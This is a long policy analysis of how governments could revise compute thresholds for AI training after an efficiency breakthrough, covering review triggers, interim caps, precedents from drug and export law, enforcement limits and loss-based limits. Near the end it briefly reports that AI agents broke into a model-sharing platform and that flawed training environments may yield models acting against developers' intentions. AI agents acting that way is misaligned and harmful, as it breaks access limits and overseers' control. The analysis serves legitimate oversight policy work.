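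These thresholds determine when a company needs stronger safeguards, and the company usually does the measuring itself. They wouldn't be reliable triggers for a public review without outside access to the data. Under Google DeepMind's version, officials would also have to decide during an emergency what "substantially" means.

### Automatic or discretionary

The choice between automatic and discretionary triggers depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let F be the cost of an unnecessary review, M the cost of missing a breakthrough, and p the probability that a warning is real. Calling a review is worthwhile if

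p > F ÷ (F + M)

If missing a breakthrough would do 20 times as much harm (M) as an unnecessary review (F), officials should call a review whenever the probability of a breakthrough is above about 5%. For a cap meant to prevent catastrophe, M could be far more than 20 times F, so even weak evidence would justify a review. The small test runs needed to check a new method cost tens of thousands of dollars, but F also includes staff time and uncertainty for developers.

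Changing the threshold by mistake does more harm than starting an unnecessary review, because it can stop harmless training runs or impose duties on many small developers. If a mistaken cut is a fifth as harmful as a missed breakthrough, the probability of a real breakthrough needed to justify the cut rises to about 17%. A measurement can therefore be good enough to start a review automatically without being good enough to change the threshold.

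Discretionary reviews tend to fail because regulators act too late. American officials took about eleven months to close a known gap in their chip export rules, and the Commission was still undecided about its threshold more than a year after DeepSeek's release. An automatic trigger would at least have set a date by which the review had to begin. Kolt and colleagues add that acting early on limited information can be worth more than acting later on good information. They compare this to a pandemic, in which closing borders is much less useful once the disease has spread. Similarly, a regulator can't recall a training method once it has been published.

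Automatic triggers fail when the rule doesn't fit the event. No measurement of pretraining efficiency would have caught R1's gain from reinforcement learning, and a trigger that relied on public models would have missed OpenAI's improvement for most of 2026. Experts should therefore be able to call a review even when no measurement has reached its limit. To discourage frivolous alerts, the rules could require support from several panel members and a written case, as the EU's alert procedure does.

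A cap probably works best with an automatic review at a threefold gap, and with expert alerts and missing reports as additional grounds for review. Officials would still decide whether to change the number. A missed breakthrough does less harm when a threshold only imposes duties, so frequent routine reviews with expert alerts may be enough in that case.

Even an automatic review can end in deadlock. If ICCAT's scientists advise that a decline in the stock warrants action and the member governments can't agree on what to do, the catch limit for the affected area falls by 10% the following year. Under MIRI's agreement, by contrast, an emergency cut lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it. A 10% reduction would be trivial after a tenfold efficiency gain, but a larger default cut would give the government that prefers delay a reason to negotiate.

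## Interim measures while the review is under way

An interim measure is a temporary restriction or duty that applies during the review. ICCAT's automatic 10% cut takes effect only after member governments have failed to agree, but much of the damage from a new training method could happen earlier, while officials are still checking the claimed efficiency gain.

The 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek-V3 performed about 6.8 × 10^22 FLOP a day, so a similar cluster could finish a run at MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days. A prepared team needs about a month to test a new method in small runs. In that time, a developer with such a cluster could train two models at the cap, and in a 90-day review it could train six. If the method is ten times as efficient, each model would be as capable as one that used to take 10^25 FLOP. Officials can lower the cap afterwards, but that won't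 remove the models already trained, and they may never find all the copies.

### The rush to start training

When a regulator announces a review, every developer learns that the limit may soon fall. A company that had planned a large run for the spring then has a reason to start now, especially if it expects the new rule to exempt runs already under way. The review could therefore increase risk for a few weeks.

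Nobody seems to have measured this effect for training runs, but American export officials took a similar problem seriously. The Commerce Department's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2012) created a temporary class of export controls, 0Y521, for technologies that no existing control covers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security does not publish these controls in draft, because it thinks advance notice to exporters would probably harm national security. It also declined to consult selected companies privately, because that would be unfair to the others. However, it shows drafts to its technical advisory committees to get the industry's views, so some companies may still learn of the controls early.

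Regulators don't need to keep an interim limit completely secret before they announce it. An exporter can ship goods in a day, but a large training run lasts for days or weeks, so a limit that arrives halfway through can still stop it. The limit should take effect when officials announce the review. Any exemption for existing runs should cover only those that began before a date already past, such as the day the new method became public, so that developers gain nothing by starting a run after the announcement.

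Regulators could also remove the reward for finishing training before the cap is lowered by applying the rules to models as well as training. Miotti's treaty would ban the possession and use of AI systems above its cap, not only their development. But a lower cap would then immediately outlaw models people already use, including some, like V3, that anyone can download. An interim measure would have to exempt those models, and the exemption would also need a cut-off date in the past.

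### From notice to a standstill

Officials have at least five options, listed here from lightest to heaviest.

| Measure | What it prevents | Main cost | Runs already begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of runs above a provisional lower line | Large runs that officials don't know about | Paperwork, and the risk that plans leak | The developer reports them within days |
| Testing before use | Release or internal use of an untested model | A delay after training | They continue, and testing follows |
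| Treating a single model as covered | One known model escaping the rules | Officials must find and justify each case | They usually continue under stricter duties |
| A provisional lower cap | New runs that could exploit the gain | Delay to harmless runs between the two caps | They stop at the lower cap unless exempt |
| A standstill on new runs | Nearly all new large models | Delay for everyone, and idle chips | They finish or pause, depending on the order |

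Notice does not stop any training runs, but it lets officials count the developers a heavier measure would affect. Miotti's treaty already has a suitable lower threshold of 10^21 FLOP, above which developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such as information security, outside audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities. Officials could temporarily ask developers for stronger evidence on runs between that threshold and the cap. The treaty also leaves countries free to regulate models below both thresholds, so a government could impose a provisional limit at home without waiting for the yearly conference.

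Testing before use, together with notice, is probably enough for rules like the EU's, which impose duties but don't ban training. It is a poor substitute for a cap, because the dangerous model already exists when testing starts, and somebody could steal it. The tests should also come before the company uses the model internally, since a model can do harm without a public release.

The EU can cover a single model below the threshold by designating it. A 2026 American order shows how fast a government can act against individual models. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on a Friday afternoon to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. The department cited national security concerns but did not define them. When a government doesn't explain its concerns,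 the company can't fix the problem and its competitors can't tell whether their own models have it too.

A provisional lower cap prevents developers from training the dangerous model while still allowing smaller runs. Officials can make a first estimate of the cap by dividing the old one by the claimed efficiency gain. This method gives developers a new reason to exaggerate, because a company that has finished its own model could stop its rivals from training theirs by claiming a large gain. The lower cap should therefore also apply to the company that made the claim.

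A standstill is useful when officials can't yet quantify the gain, but it gives competitors time to catch up. Parekh (2026), outlining Amodei's latest essay in *AI*, reports Amodei's view that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A 90-day standstill in the United States alone would use up a quarter to half of a lead that size. It seems better to limit a standstill to the first few days, or to have the main competing countries adopt it together.

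Either kind of ban also has to be enforced. The "pause button" that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would include chips that work only with a valid licence, and clusters that shut down automatically or by remote command. They acknowledge that some of these mechanisms aren't ready. Until they are, officials would have to rely on inspectors, cloud providers and the developers' own reports.

### What to do with runs in progress

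A run that began before the new method became public probably uses older methods, and publication doesn't make it more dangerous. Stopping such a run does little for safety unless the developer switches to the new method partway through. Officials could let it continue up to the old cap if the developer keeps to its original plan and inspectors can check the code and records.

The developer that announced the method is an exception, because it may have been using the method for months. Any company that discovered the method independently and kept quiet is also an exception. Their runs should stop at the provisional cap no matter when they started.

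Pausing a run is less wasteful than cancelling it, because developers save checkpoints (copies of the model at intermediate stages) and can resume from them. If a developer left 2,048 chips idle for 30 days at $2 per GPU-hour, the pause would cost about $2.9 million, compared with about $1.7 million for a whole run of 10^24 FLOP at DeepSeek's price per operation. The loss would usually be much less, because the developer could use the chips to serve users or run smaller experiments.

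The rule also has to define when a run begins. If it counted any run that had processed its first token, a developer could start a dozen nominal runs to reserve places under the old cap. A better test is whether the developer had registered the run's size, data and methods before the cut-off date. A regulator that already monitors runs at this scale would have those records.

### Waits and pauses that AI researchers and companies have proposed

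Existing proposals contain several holds designed for other purposes. Miotti's emergency plans are for stopping a training run at the existing cap or keeping a dangerous model from spreading. Rehearsing them would also help governments enforce a provisional cap, but the plans don't provide a way to choose one.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a rule on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes this passage and another in which Amodei supports a government power to block training or deployment that presents an unacceptable risk. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure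 for using that power, to avoid arbitrary and secretive decisions, and the order against Anthropic shows why a company might ask for one.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models as an experiment, with safety and security work exempt. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly short. He makes what he considers an optimistic assumption, that six more generations of models separate the takeoff of self-improvement from a critical level of capability, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

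Two analyses have estimated how much time such waits would gain.

| Hold | Lifland's median delay | Gould and Bostock's delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after each model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 126 days |
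| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days | Not estimated |

The estimates for the waiting periods are similar, but both come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they don't confirm each other. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) say the effect is modest because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the one being held back.

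In a threshold review, a wait of this kind would come too late to stop a developer from training a dangerous model, but it could still prevent that model from being used to help find the next efficiency gain while officials decide how to respond to the last one.

Anthropic imposed the six-week delay on itself. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the company postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company had used the time to move staff to security work and fix over 18,000 security issues. He still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland thinks his estimate of the delay's effect, two to three days, is slightly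 too low, but the effect is still small because research on new methods continued. A standstill on large runs would have a similarly small effect if that research continued.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) considers a longer hold, in which companies would train no model with a lower pretraining loss for at least a few months. Larsen and colleagues worry mainly that an algorithmic overhang would build up, so that capabilities could jump almost back to the original trend when the limit ended or one company broke it. Somebody could also leak or steal the unused methods. Over 90 days, though, ordinary progress would add an overhang of only 1.3-fold if the yearly gain is threefold, or 1.8-fold if it is tenfold. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit, arguing that an overhang does net harm only if the later speed-up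 outweighs the time gained.

They also point out that a limit on pretraining leaves developers free to train existing models further, and they think today's pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers that way. Further training can take relatively little compute. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 with only about a fifth more. A hold therefore needs to cover later training too, or developers will move their effort there.

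### Temporary controls on drugs, exports and disease

Other fields have written temporary controls into law, with a named decision-maker and, usually, an end date.

| Control | Who decides | On what grounds | How long it lasts | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary scheduling of a drug in US law | The Attorney General | An imminent hazard to public safety | Two years, plus up to one more | It lapses, or the ordinary procedure concludes |
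| Provisional control under the 1961 UN drug convention | The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs | A notification about a new substance | No fixed limit | The Commission makes its final decision |
| US export class 0Y521 | The Commerce Department, with Defense and State agreeing | A significant military or intelligence advantage, or foreign policy | One year, with two one-year extensions and possibly more | It lapses unless officials extend or replace it |
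| Temporary recommendations under the International Health Regulations | The head of the World Health Organization (WHO), after hearing an emergency committee | An international public health emergency | Three months, renewable | They lapse, or the WHO ends them |

American drug law requires less evidence for a temporary order than for a permanent one. Under section 811 of Title 21 of the U.S. Code, the Attorney General normally needs a scientific and medical evaluation from the health secretary, and can't control a drug if the secretary recommends against it. For a temporary order, the Attorney General has to consider the secretary's comments but doesn't need approval, and has to weigh only three of the usual eight factors: the history and pattern of abuse, its extent, and the risk to public health. The equivalent for a compute cap would be to act on a plausible claim of an efficiency gain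 and measure the gain fully before the permanent decision.

The Attorney General must publish the grounds for a temporary drug order at least 30 days before issuing it. That wait would be much too long for a compute cap, but officials could publish their grounds on the day the cap takes effect. Courts can't review these drug orders. Applying the same rule to an emergency cap would protect it from a quick injunction but leave developers with little protection against a careless official, so a short expiry would matter more.

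The ordinary procedure can easily outlast a temporary order. In 2012 Congress lengthened temporary drug orders from one year to two, and the possible extension from six months to a year. Before setting an expiry date for an interim cap, a regulator should check that its review can finish by then.

Article 3 of the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs lets the UN Commission require all member countries to apply the treaty's strictest ordinary controls to a new substance while the WHO is still assessing it. The 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances only requires countries to consider provisional control. This difference would be important for a compute treaty, because under the weaker rule developers could move their training runs to countries that considered a lower cap and declined it.

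National law then has to put the international decision into effect. Under the U.S. Code, if the usual procedure won't finish before a deadline under the 1971 convention, the Attorney General must issue a temporary order that meets the country's minimum obligations and lasts until permanent controls take effect. Without a similar law for compute, a country might spend most of a 30-day emergency period working out how to make the new cap binding on its own companies.

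The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) has already used class 0Y521 on AI software. In January 2020 it began requiring a licence to export certain software for training neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images, for every destination except Canada. It accepted comments afterwards, until 6 March, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes New 0Y521 Control on Certain Machine Learning* (2020). The bureau can extend such a control for a second and third year only if the government has proposed a permanent one to the relevant international group.

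But the international group may be slow. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) explains that the United States submitted its proposal within the first year to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls among its member countries. The group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, and had too little time to discuss the proposal in 2021. The bureau extended the one-year control twice, to January 2023, so it lasted three years. When the bureau created this class of controls, some commenters objected that three years was too long, but the final rule allowed even longer extensions where a senior official finds them in the national interest.

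The three months allowed under the International Health Regulations is closer to what a compute review needs. Under Article 15, the WHO's temporary recommendations expire automatically unless its head extends them, for up to three months at a time. Governments can ignore these recommendations, so a binding cap on training needs more safeguards, including a decision by someone other than the official who issued the first order.

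### Ninety days from claim to decision

Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP and monitors those above 10^22, as MIRI proposes, but has no list of approved techniques. Training a dangerous model takes exactly 10^24 FLOP until a developer publishes a method that supposedly cuts this tenfold. If ordinary progress also continues to cut the compute required threefold a year, it falls by another factor of 1.3 over 90 days, to 7.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The provisional cap is therefore set just below that, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

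| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer publishes its method and claims a tenfold gain |
| 1 | The head of the technical body finds the claim plausible, publishes the grounds and lowers the cap immediately; runs that have passed it or would pass it pause; the claimant may not use or release models trained with the method until officials have tested them |
| 4 | Developers report every run above 10^22 FLOP, with its starting date and methods |
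| 10 | Inspectors allow runs that began before day 0 with older methods to resume, up to the old cap |
| 30 | An expert panel publishes the results of small test runs; the order lapses unless a gain of at least threefold is still plausible |
| 60 | The panel publishes larger tests and proposes a new cap; governments and developers comment |
| 90 | Member governments adopt a new cap, or the order lapses |

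The panel's first tests would be the runs of up to 10^22 FLOP described earlier, which cost a little under $50,000. Larger tests could use 5 × 10^22 FLOP, still below the provisional cap. One run with the new method and one without would cost a total of about $170,000 at DeepSeek's price, and each would take about six days on 256 chips at V3's speed.

If the breakthrough is real, the small tests might show an eight- to twelvefold gain, and the order continues past day 30. Without the order, a developer with V3's cluster could have trained six models at the old cap by day 90, each using far more compute than a dangerous model now requires. With the order, the developer has about a day before the limit falls, during which the cluster can perform 6.8 × 10^22 FLOP, not quite enough to train one dangerous model. A cluster ten times as large could train one in under four hours, though few developers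 would have the method working that soon.

The order can't undo what the claimant did before day 0. If the claimant has already trained a dangerous model and published its parameters, as DeepSeek published those of V3, a requirement to test before use comes too late. If the claimant has kept the model private, the requirement could make a great deal of difference.

Suppose the claim is a false alarm. The developer compared its model with an inefficient one, as many people did when they compared V3 with Llama, and the panel finds only a 1.2-fold gain. The order lapses on day 30. Runs that began before day 0 have lost about nine days, and new runs between the two caps have lost up to 29. If 20 developers had each left a cluster the size of V3's idle for those 29 days, the total cost would be about $57 million. The real figure would probably be far lower, because most developers would use their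 chips for other work. A false alarm on this scale is tolerable once or twice a year but not every month, so officials should require new evidence before issuing a second order on the same claim.

The day-30 results may be ambiguous, because some methods show little benefit in small runs. If the panel can't rule out a threefold gain, the order continues and harmless runs wait longer. That delay seems right for a cap against catastrophic risk, but the panel should raise the provisional cap if the evidence points to a smaller gain than the developer claimed. If V3's release on 26 December 2024 had been day 0, the first results would have been due on 25 January, two days before Nvidia's shares fell. A measured fourfold gain would have justified a provisional cap of about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, with the same allowance for ordinary progress.

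Day 90 is the weakest point in the timetable. If the governments accept the evidence but can't agree on a number, the cap jumps back to 10^24 FLOP, now 13 times too high, and developers can immediately use every method they have held back. The order could instead lapse gradually, with the provisional cap doubling every 30 days until it reaches the old one. From 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, that would take almost four months. Larsen and colleagues also mention lifting limits gradually to avoid a sudden jump. A government that wanted the old cap back would still get it eventually, but would gain less by refusing to agree.

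## Setting the new threshold, and when a lower number is not enough

If the panel's tests confirm the gain, officials have until day 90 to set a lasting threshold. They divide the old threshold by the gain, add a margin for uncertainty, and check which additional developers the result would cover.

### From a measured gain to a number

Dividing the old threshold by the efficiency gain preserves whatever protection that threshold gave. Cutting it tenfold to match a tenfold gain doesn't make the original guess any better. MIRI describes its own cap of 10^24 FLOP as a gamble, and compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. If the review also finds that models under the old cap were already dangerous, officials need to choose a new starting point before they adjust for the gain.

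Officials also need to know the efficiency gain at the right scale. The new cap should be the amount of compute the new method needs to match what the old method produced at 10^24 FLOP. If that is around 10^23 FLOP, the panel's larger tests are close enough to that scale. For thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, officials would probably have to rely on developers' own full-size runs.

The margin depends on which mistake costs more. Suppose that the harm from a wrong threshold grows with its distance from the right one on a logarithmic scale, and that a threshold that is too high does K times as much harm as one equally far too low. Expected harm is then lowest if officials divide by a gain G chosen so that

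probability that the true gain is below G = K ÷ (K + 1)

Suppose the best estimate from the tests is a tenfold gain, with a 5% chance that it is below fivefold and a 5% chance that it is above twentyfold. For a cap, where K might be 20, the formula gives a probability of about 95%, so officials should divide the threshold by 20. For a reporting duty, where the two mistakes might be equally harmful, they should divide it by 10.

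The new threshold also has to remain suitable until the next revision. If a fixed schedule of reductions is still in effect, it will account for ordinary progress in training efficiency. Otherwise, officials have to allow for that progress when they set the threshold.

| | Cap, previously 10^24 FLOP | Reporting duty, previously 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| After dividing by the gain | 5 × 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
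| After allowing for a year of threefold progress, if there is no schedule | 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Cost of a run at the lowest figure, at DeepSeek's price | $28,000 | $560,000 |

At $28,000 a run, the cap would restrict university departments and very small companies. The monitoring threshold has to fall as well, which is harder on small users. MIRI set it at 10^22 FLOP so that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident. After a tenfold cut, it would cover runs that cost about $1,700.

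If a new cap covers many harmless projects, exempting them by type is safer than raising the cap for everyone. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett would allow some training aimed at narrow, safe domains. Inspectors would then have to confirm, for example, that a model described as a weather forecaster really is one. A reporting duty leaves more room to compromise on the number, because a model that escapes the duty is still legal and officials can designate it individually, as the EU can.

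### Models trained between the old and new thresholds

A cut from 10^24 to 5 × 10^22 FLOP leaves many existing models above the new cap. Developers trained most of them with older methods, and under the assumptions behind the original cap these models aren't dangerous. Barnett's plan would let people keep using existing models for the same reason. Officials can therefore exempt models finished with older methods before the cut-off date and test only those trained with the new method.

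The exemption should cover using a model but not training it further. Otherwise a developer could take an exempt model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP and improve it with the new method. If the original training compute counts toward the new cap, any further training puts the model over it. Officials should also restrict how developers use exempt models to generate training data, or developers could distil them into small models that stay under the cap.

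If testing shows that an existing model is dangerous, banning further training isn't enough, and officials would also have to control where the model runs. That would be very hard for a published model, because the parameters of the top open models take up only around one terabyte, by Barnett's estimate, and fit on a portable drive. It is still possible to restrict access to a model that its developer has kept private.

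For a reporting duty, existing models can come under the new rule after a transition period. The EU gave providers of existing models two years. Two years would be too long after a breakthrough, because the models that used the new method are the reason for the revision. A few months should be enough for testing and paperwork.

### Correcting a mistaken cut

Officials may have good evidence for lowering a cap and still be wrong. A method that gave a tenfold gain in small runs might give much less in larger ones. The cap is easier to correct if the original decision recorded the starting threshold, the gain, the margin and the allowance for ordinary progress separately. Officials can then replace the mistaken figure without debating the others again.

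Suppose a schedule has lowered the new cap from 5 × 10^22 to 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP after one year, and better tests then show that the gain was almost certainly no more than threefold. The corrected cap is

10^24 ÷ (3 × 3) ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

One factor of three accounts for the efficiency gain and the other for a year of ordinary progress. The cap should therefore rise 6.7-fold but stay below its original level. Even if the claim was entirely false, the right cap would be 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because ordinary progress would still have made the old cap too high.

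The evidence for a correction needs as much scrutiny as the original claim. A developer that wants a higher cap can make a method look weak by implementing it badly, so at least two independent teams should repeat the tests. If the teams get different results, officials could double the cap each month while more results come in, and stop if a result supports the original estimate. At that rate, a 6.7-fold increase would take about three months.

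Under a treaty, politics may be a bigger obstacle to reversing a mistaken cut. MIRI's draft gives both the United States and China a veto over ordinary changes, so either could block the reversal if the cut slowed the other country more. To prevent this, the cut could include a clause that returns the cap to a figure calculated in advance unless new tests confirm the efficiency gain within a year. But the same clause would weaken a correct cut if one country obstructed the tests, so a refusal to take part in testing should pause the one-year deadline.

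### The American dispute over 10^25 FLOP

US policymakers and companies are already debating a tenfold cut in the threshold, without an emergency. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, which has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and called that number a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for models from large developers. In October David Sacks responded to a bill circulating in Congress, which he said Anthropic had written. In a post partly reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

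Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei had called for federal legislation. EconoTimes reports that he argued rich companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small firms and independent developers, so the rules could favour established companies. He put the leading models at a hundred times the proposed threshold.

Four days later, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Sam McCandlish argued on Anthropic's behalf that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss some highly capable models, since most of that year's Claude models had used less. He said the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models, had fallen outside the rules because they relied on this figure. He also expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers,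 because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

The two sides' figures are compatible because the largest runs can use 10^27 FLOP while a more efficient developer reaches similar capabilities with less than 10^26. Sacks compares the threshold with the size of the largest runs, while McCandlish considers what models below it can do. If the law is meant to cover dangerous capabilities, the hundredfold gap is not itself an objection.

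The cost to smaller firms is a better objection. At DeepSeek's price per operation, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $170 million and one of 10^25 about $17 million. A startup that can raise $17 million for one run may still have nobody to write safety reports. McCandlish's point about Anthropic doesn't resolve this. The lower threshold may cover more Claude models than rival ones, but Anthropic already has staff for the work, while a company newly covered by the law has to hire them. Defining a large developer by revenue could settle much of the dispute, because most startups would then be exempt whatever the compute threshold.

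A cut to exactly 10^25 FLOP is defensible but not precise, because whether efficiency gains justify it depends on the starting date. SB 53 became law in September 2025. If the threshold had fallen in line with threefold annual progress since then, it would have been 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP by December 2026. Reaching 10^25 by then would have required about sevenfold progress a year. But California took its number from the federal order of October 2023, and threefold annual progress since that date would have lowered the threshold to 3.3 × 10^24.

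Legislators could also separate the two purposes. They could require developers to give notice of models above 10^25 FLOP, which takes little effort, and impose the heavier duties only above 10^26 FLOP or if an evaluation found dangerous capabilities. McCandlish thinks regulation should consider a model's actual capabilities and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of single training runs.

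### How low a cap can go

A cap binds only developers whose runs officials can find. MIRI's agreement would leave clusters of up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities, and the company or government that owns one could train on it in secret. The most it could do is

number of chips × rated speed × share of that speed achieved × time

MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, which would be longer than any previous training run and might give someone time to notice. This assumes that the chips run at their full rated speed. At 40% of that speed, which is typical of large runs, the training would take five years. A tenfold gain in training efficiency would divide both times by ten.

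| Efficiency gain since the cap was set | Compute needed for the same capability | Time at full rated speed | Time at 40% of rated speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^24 FLOP | 730 days | 5 years |
| Tenfold | 10^23 FLOP | 73 days | 6 months |
| Hundredfold | 10^22 FLOP | 7 days | 18 days |
| Thousandfold | 10^21 FLOP | 18 hours | 2 days |

If officials could expect to discover a secret run within 90 days, a cluster of this size would perform about 4.9 × 10^22 FLOP before they found it. That is the lowest cap they could enforce against someone determined to hide. The worked example's cap of 5 × 10^22 is just above that limit, and the cap of 1.7 × 10^22 is below it. Officials could still adopt the lower cap, but it would mainly restrain developers who obey the law or use monitored data centres.

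Governments can lower the floor by monitoring smaller clusters. A limit of four chips instead of 16 would reduce it fourfold, but inspectors would have far more sites to find, and MIRI concedes that even clusters of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably. A developer could also train one model across several permitted clusters linked by the internet, which would raise the floor again. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, though a competent adversary might evade the providers' checks.

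Even without a breakthrough, a cap eventually reaches the floor. If a dangerous model initially takes 10^24 FLOP and efficiency triples each year, the requirement falls to the floor in about 2.7 years. A tenfold breakthrough at the start would shorten that to about seven and a half months. If efficiency instead improves tenfold each year, the requirement reaches the floor in 16 months without the breakthrough and in less than four with it. MIRI expected its agreement to take effect one to two years after it proposed the numbers, so some of this time would pass before the cap applied.

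Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that if progress continues, compute-based control will probably become infeasible at some point, for example when a single consumer graphics chip can train a catastrophically dangerous model. He considers the loss of control through better algorithms almost impossible to reverse, since people can't be made to forget a method. A single H100 running at 40% of its rated speed performs about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days. On the assumptions above, it could train a dangerous model in that time after a little over five years of threefold progress a year, or two and a half years of tenfold progress a year.

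Some people suspect that this point is already close. backslashN warned that McCandlish's disclosure undermined Plan A, a proposal that would let developers publish better algorithms because governments would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. That worry seems premature for the models in question. A run just under 10^26 FLOP would take 16 H100s about 500 years at 40% of their rated speed, so the clusters that train such models are still easy to find. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, however, then in 2.7 years the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in about a year.

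A commenter on MIRI's post thought superintelligence might be possible with only 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours on one H100. He argued that a cap that low would be so impractical to enforce that governments should plan to avoid needing one. The obvious way to do so is to slow the discovery of better methods.

### Restricting research on algorithms

A compute cap might slow the research on its own, since researchers need compute for experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this on 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he estimated the total compute used in the experiments of the paper that introduced it, and the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many of the innovations would still have been possible under caps of different sizes.

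About half of the 36 would have been possible even if researchers had been limited to the compute that trained GPT-2, a model from 2019, and about half would have been possible with a limit of eight H100s. Nine needed a negligible amount of compute, often because they performed the same calculation more efficiently and nobody had to train a full model to check the result. Training all the models in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in about 11 hours at its rated speed.

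The study may understate the compute that innovation takes. It leaves out failed experiments, and it often misses the later work that showed a method still helped in large models. But researchers under a cap would use compute more sparingly, so some innovations that appear to need more than the cap allows might have been possible anyway. The study also counts innovations without weighting them by how much they improved efficiency, so a cap that blocked half of them might have prevented much more or much less than half of the progress.

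Compute caps could slow research more as experiments grow. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the requirement rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued until 2028, the median requirement would reach 10^24 FLOP, and capping a project's total compute at that level might then slow research noticeably. MIRI's cap, however, applies to each run separately, so a project could stay within it by dividing its work into many smaller runs.

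Governments would therefore need to restrict the research directly. MIRI's list of approved techniques for monitored runs would remove much of the reward for finding new ones. Barnett thinks some limits on research are probably necessary if a government wants to restrain AI for more than a few months. In a later paper, Barnett suggests tracking the researchers who could advance the frontier and interviewing them regularly about their work. There are still relatively few of them, so other countries might notice if a government recruited the best for a secret programme.

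This would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate. Even governments with nothing to hide might refuse inspections of classified programmes. AI systems that can do the research themselves would be a bigger problem, because interviews with people wouldn't reveal what the systems had found. The restrictions would have to be in place before automation went that far, which is a reason to start planning them before a breakthrough.

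### Limits on pretraining loss

For developers they can inspect, officials could also limit pretraining loss instead of compute. If a new method makes training ten times as efficient, a model reaches the forbidden loss with a tenth of the compute, but the limit still applies at the same loss, so nobody has to measure the gain or lower the compute threshold. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase considers loss a much better basis than compute for this reason.

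Pachocki argues that most of what AI systems can do comes from training them to predict a very large amount of data, so better prediction is the key to tracking their progress. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of the proposal, in which developers would agree on a first limit based on loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross it until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitoring of the reasoning that models write out.

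Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when OpenAI's log-perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. The company's unreleased model from November had already reached 0.732. At the rate METR found for 2026, the next model could reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. If the first limit is to come before that range, developers have very little time to agree on it.

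Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but lists three drawbacks to using it as a limit, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes in detail. First, loss doesn't register reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Second, a developer could change its training, at almost no cost, so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable. Third, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

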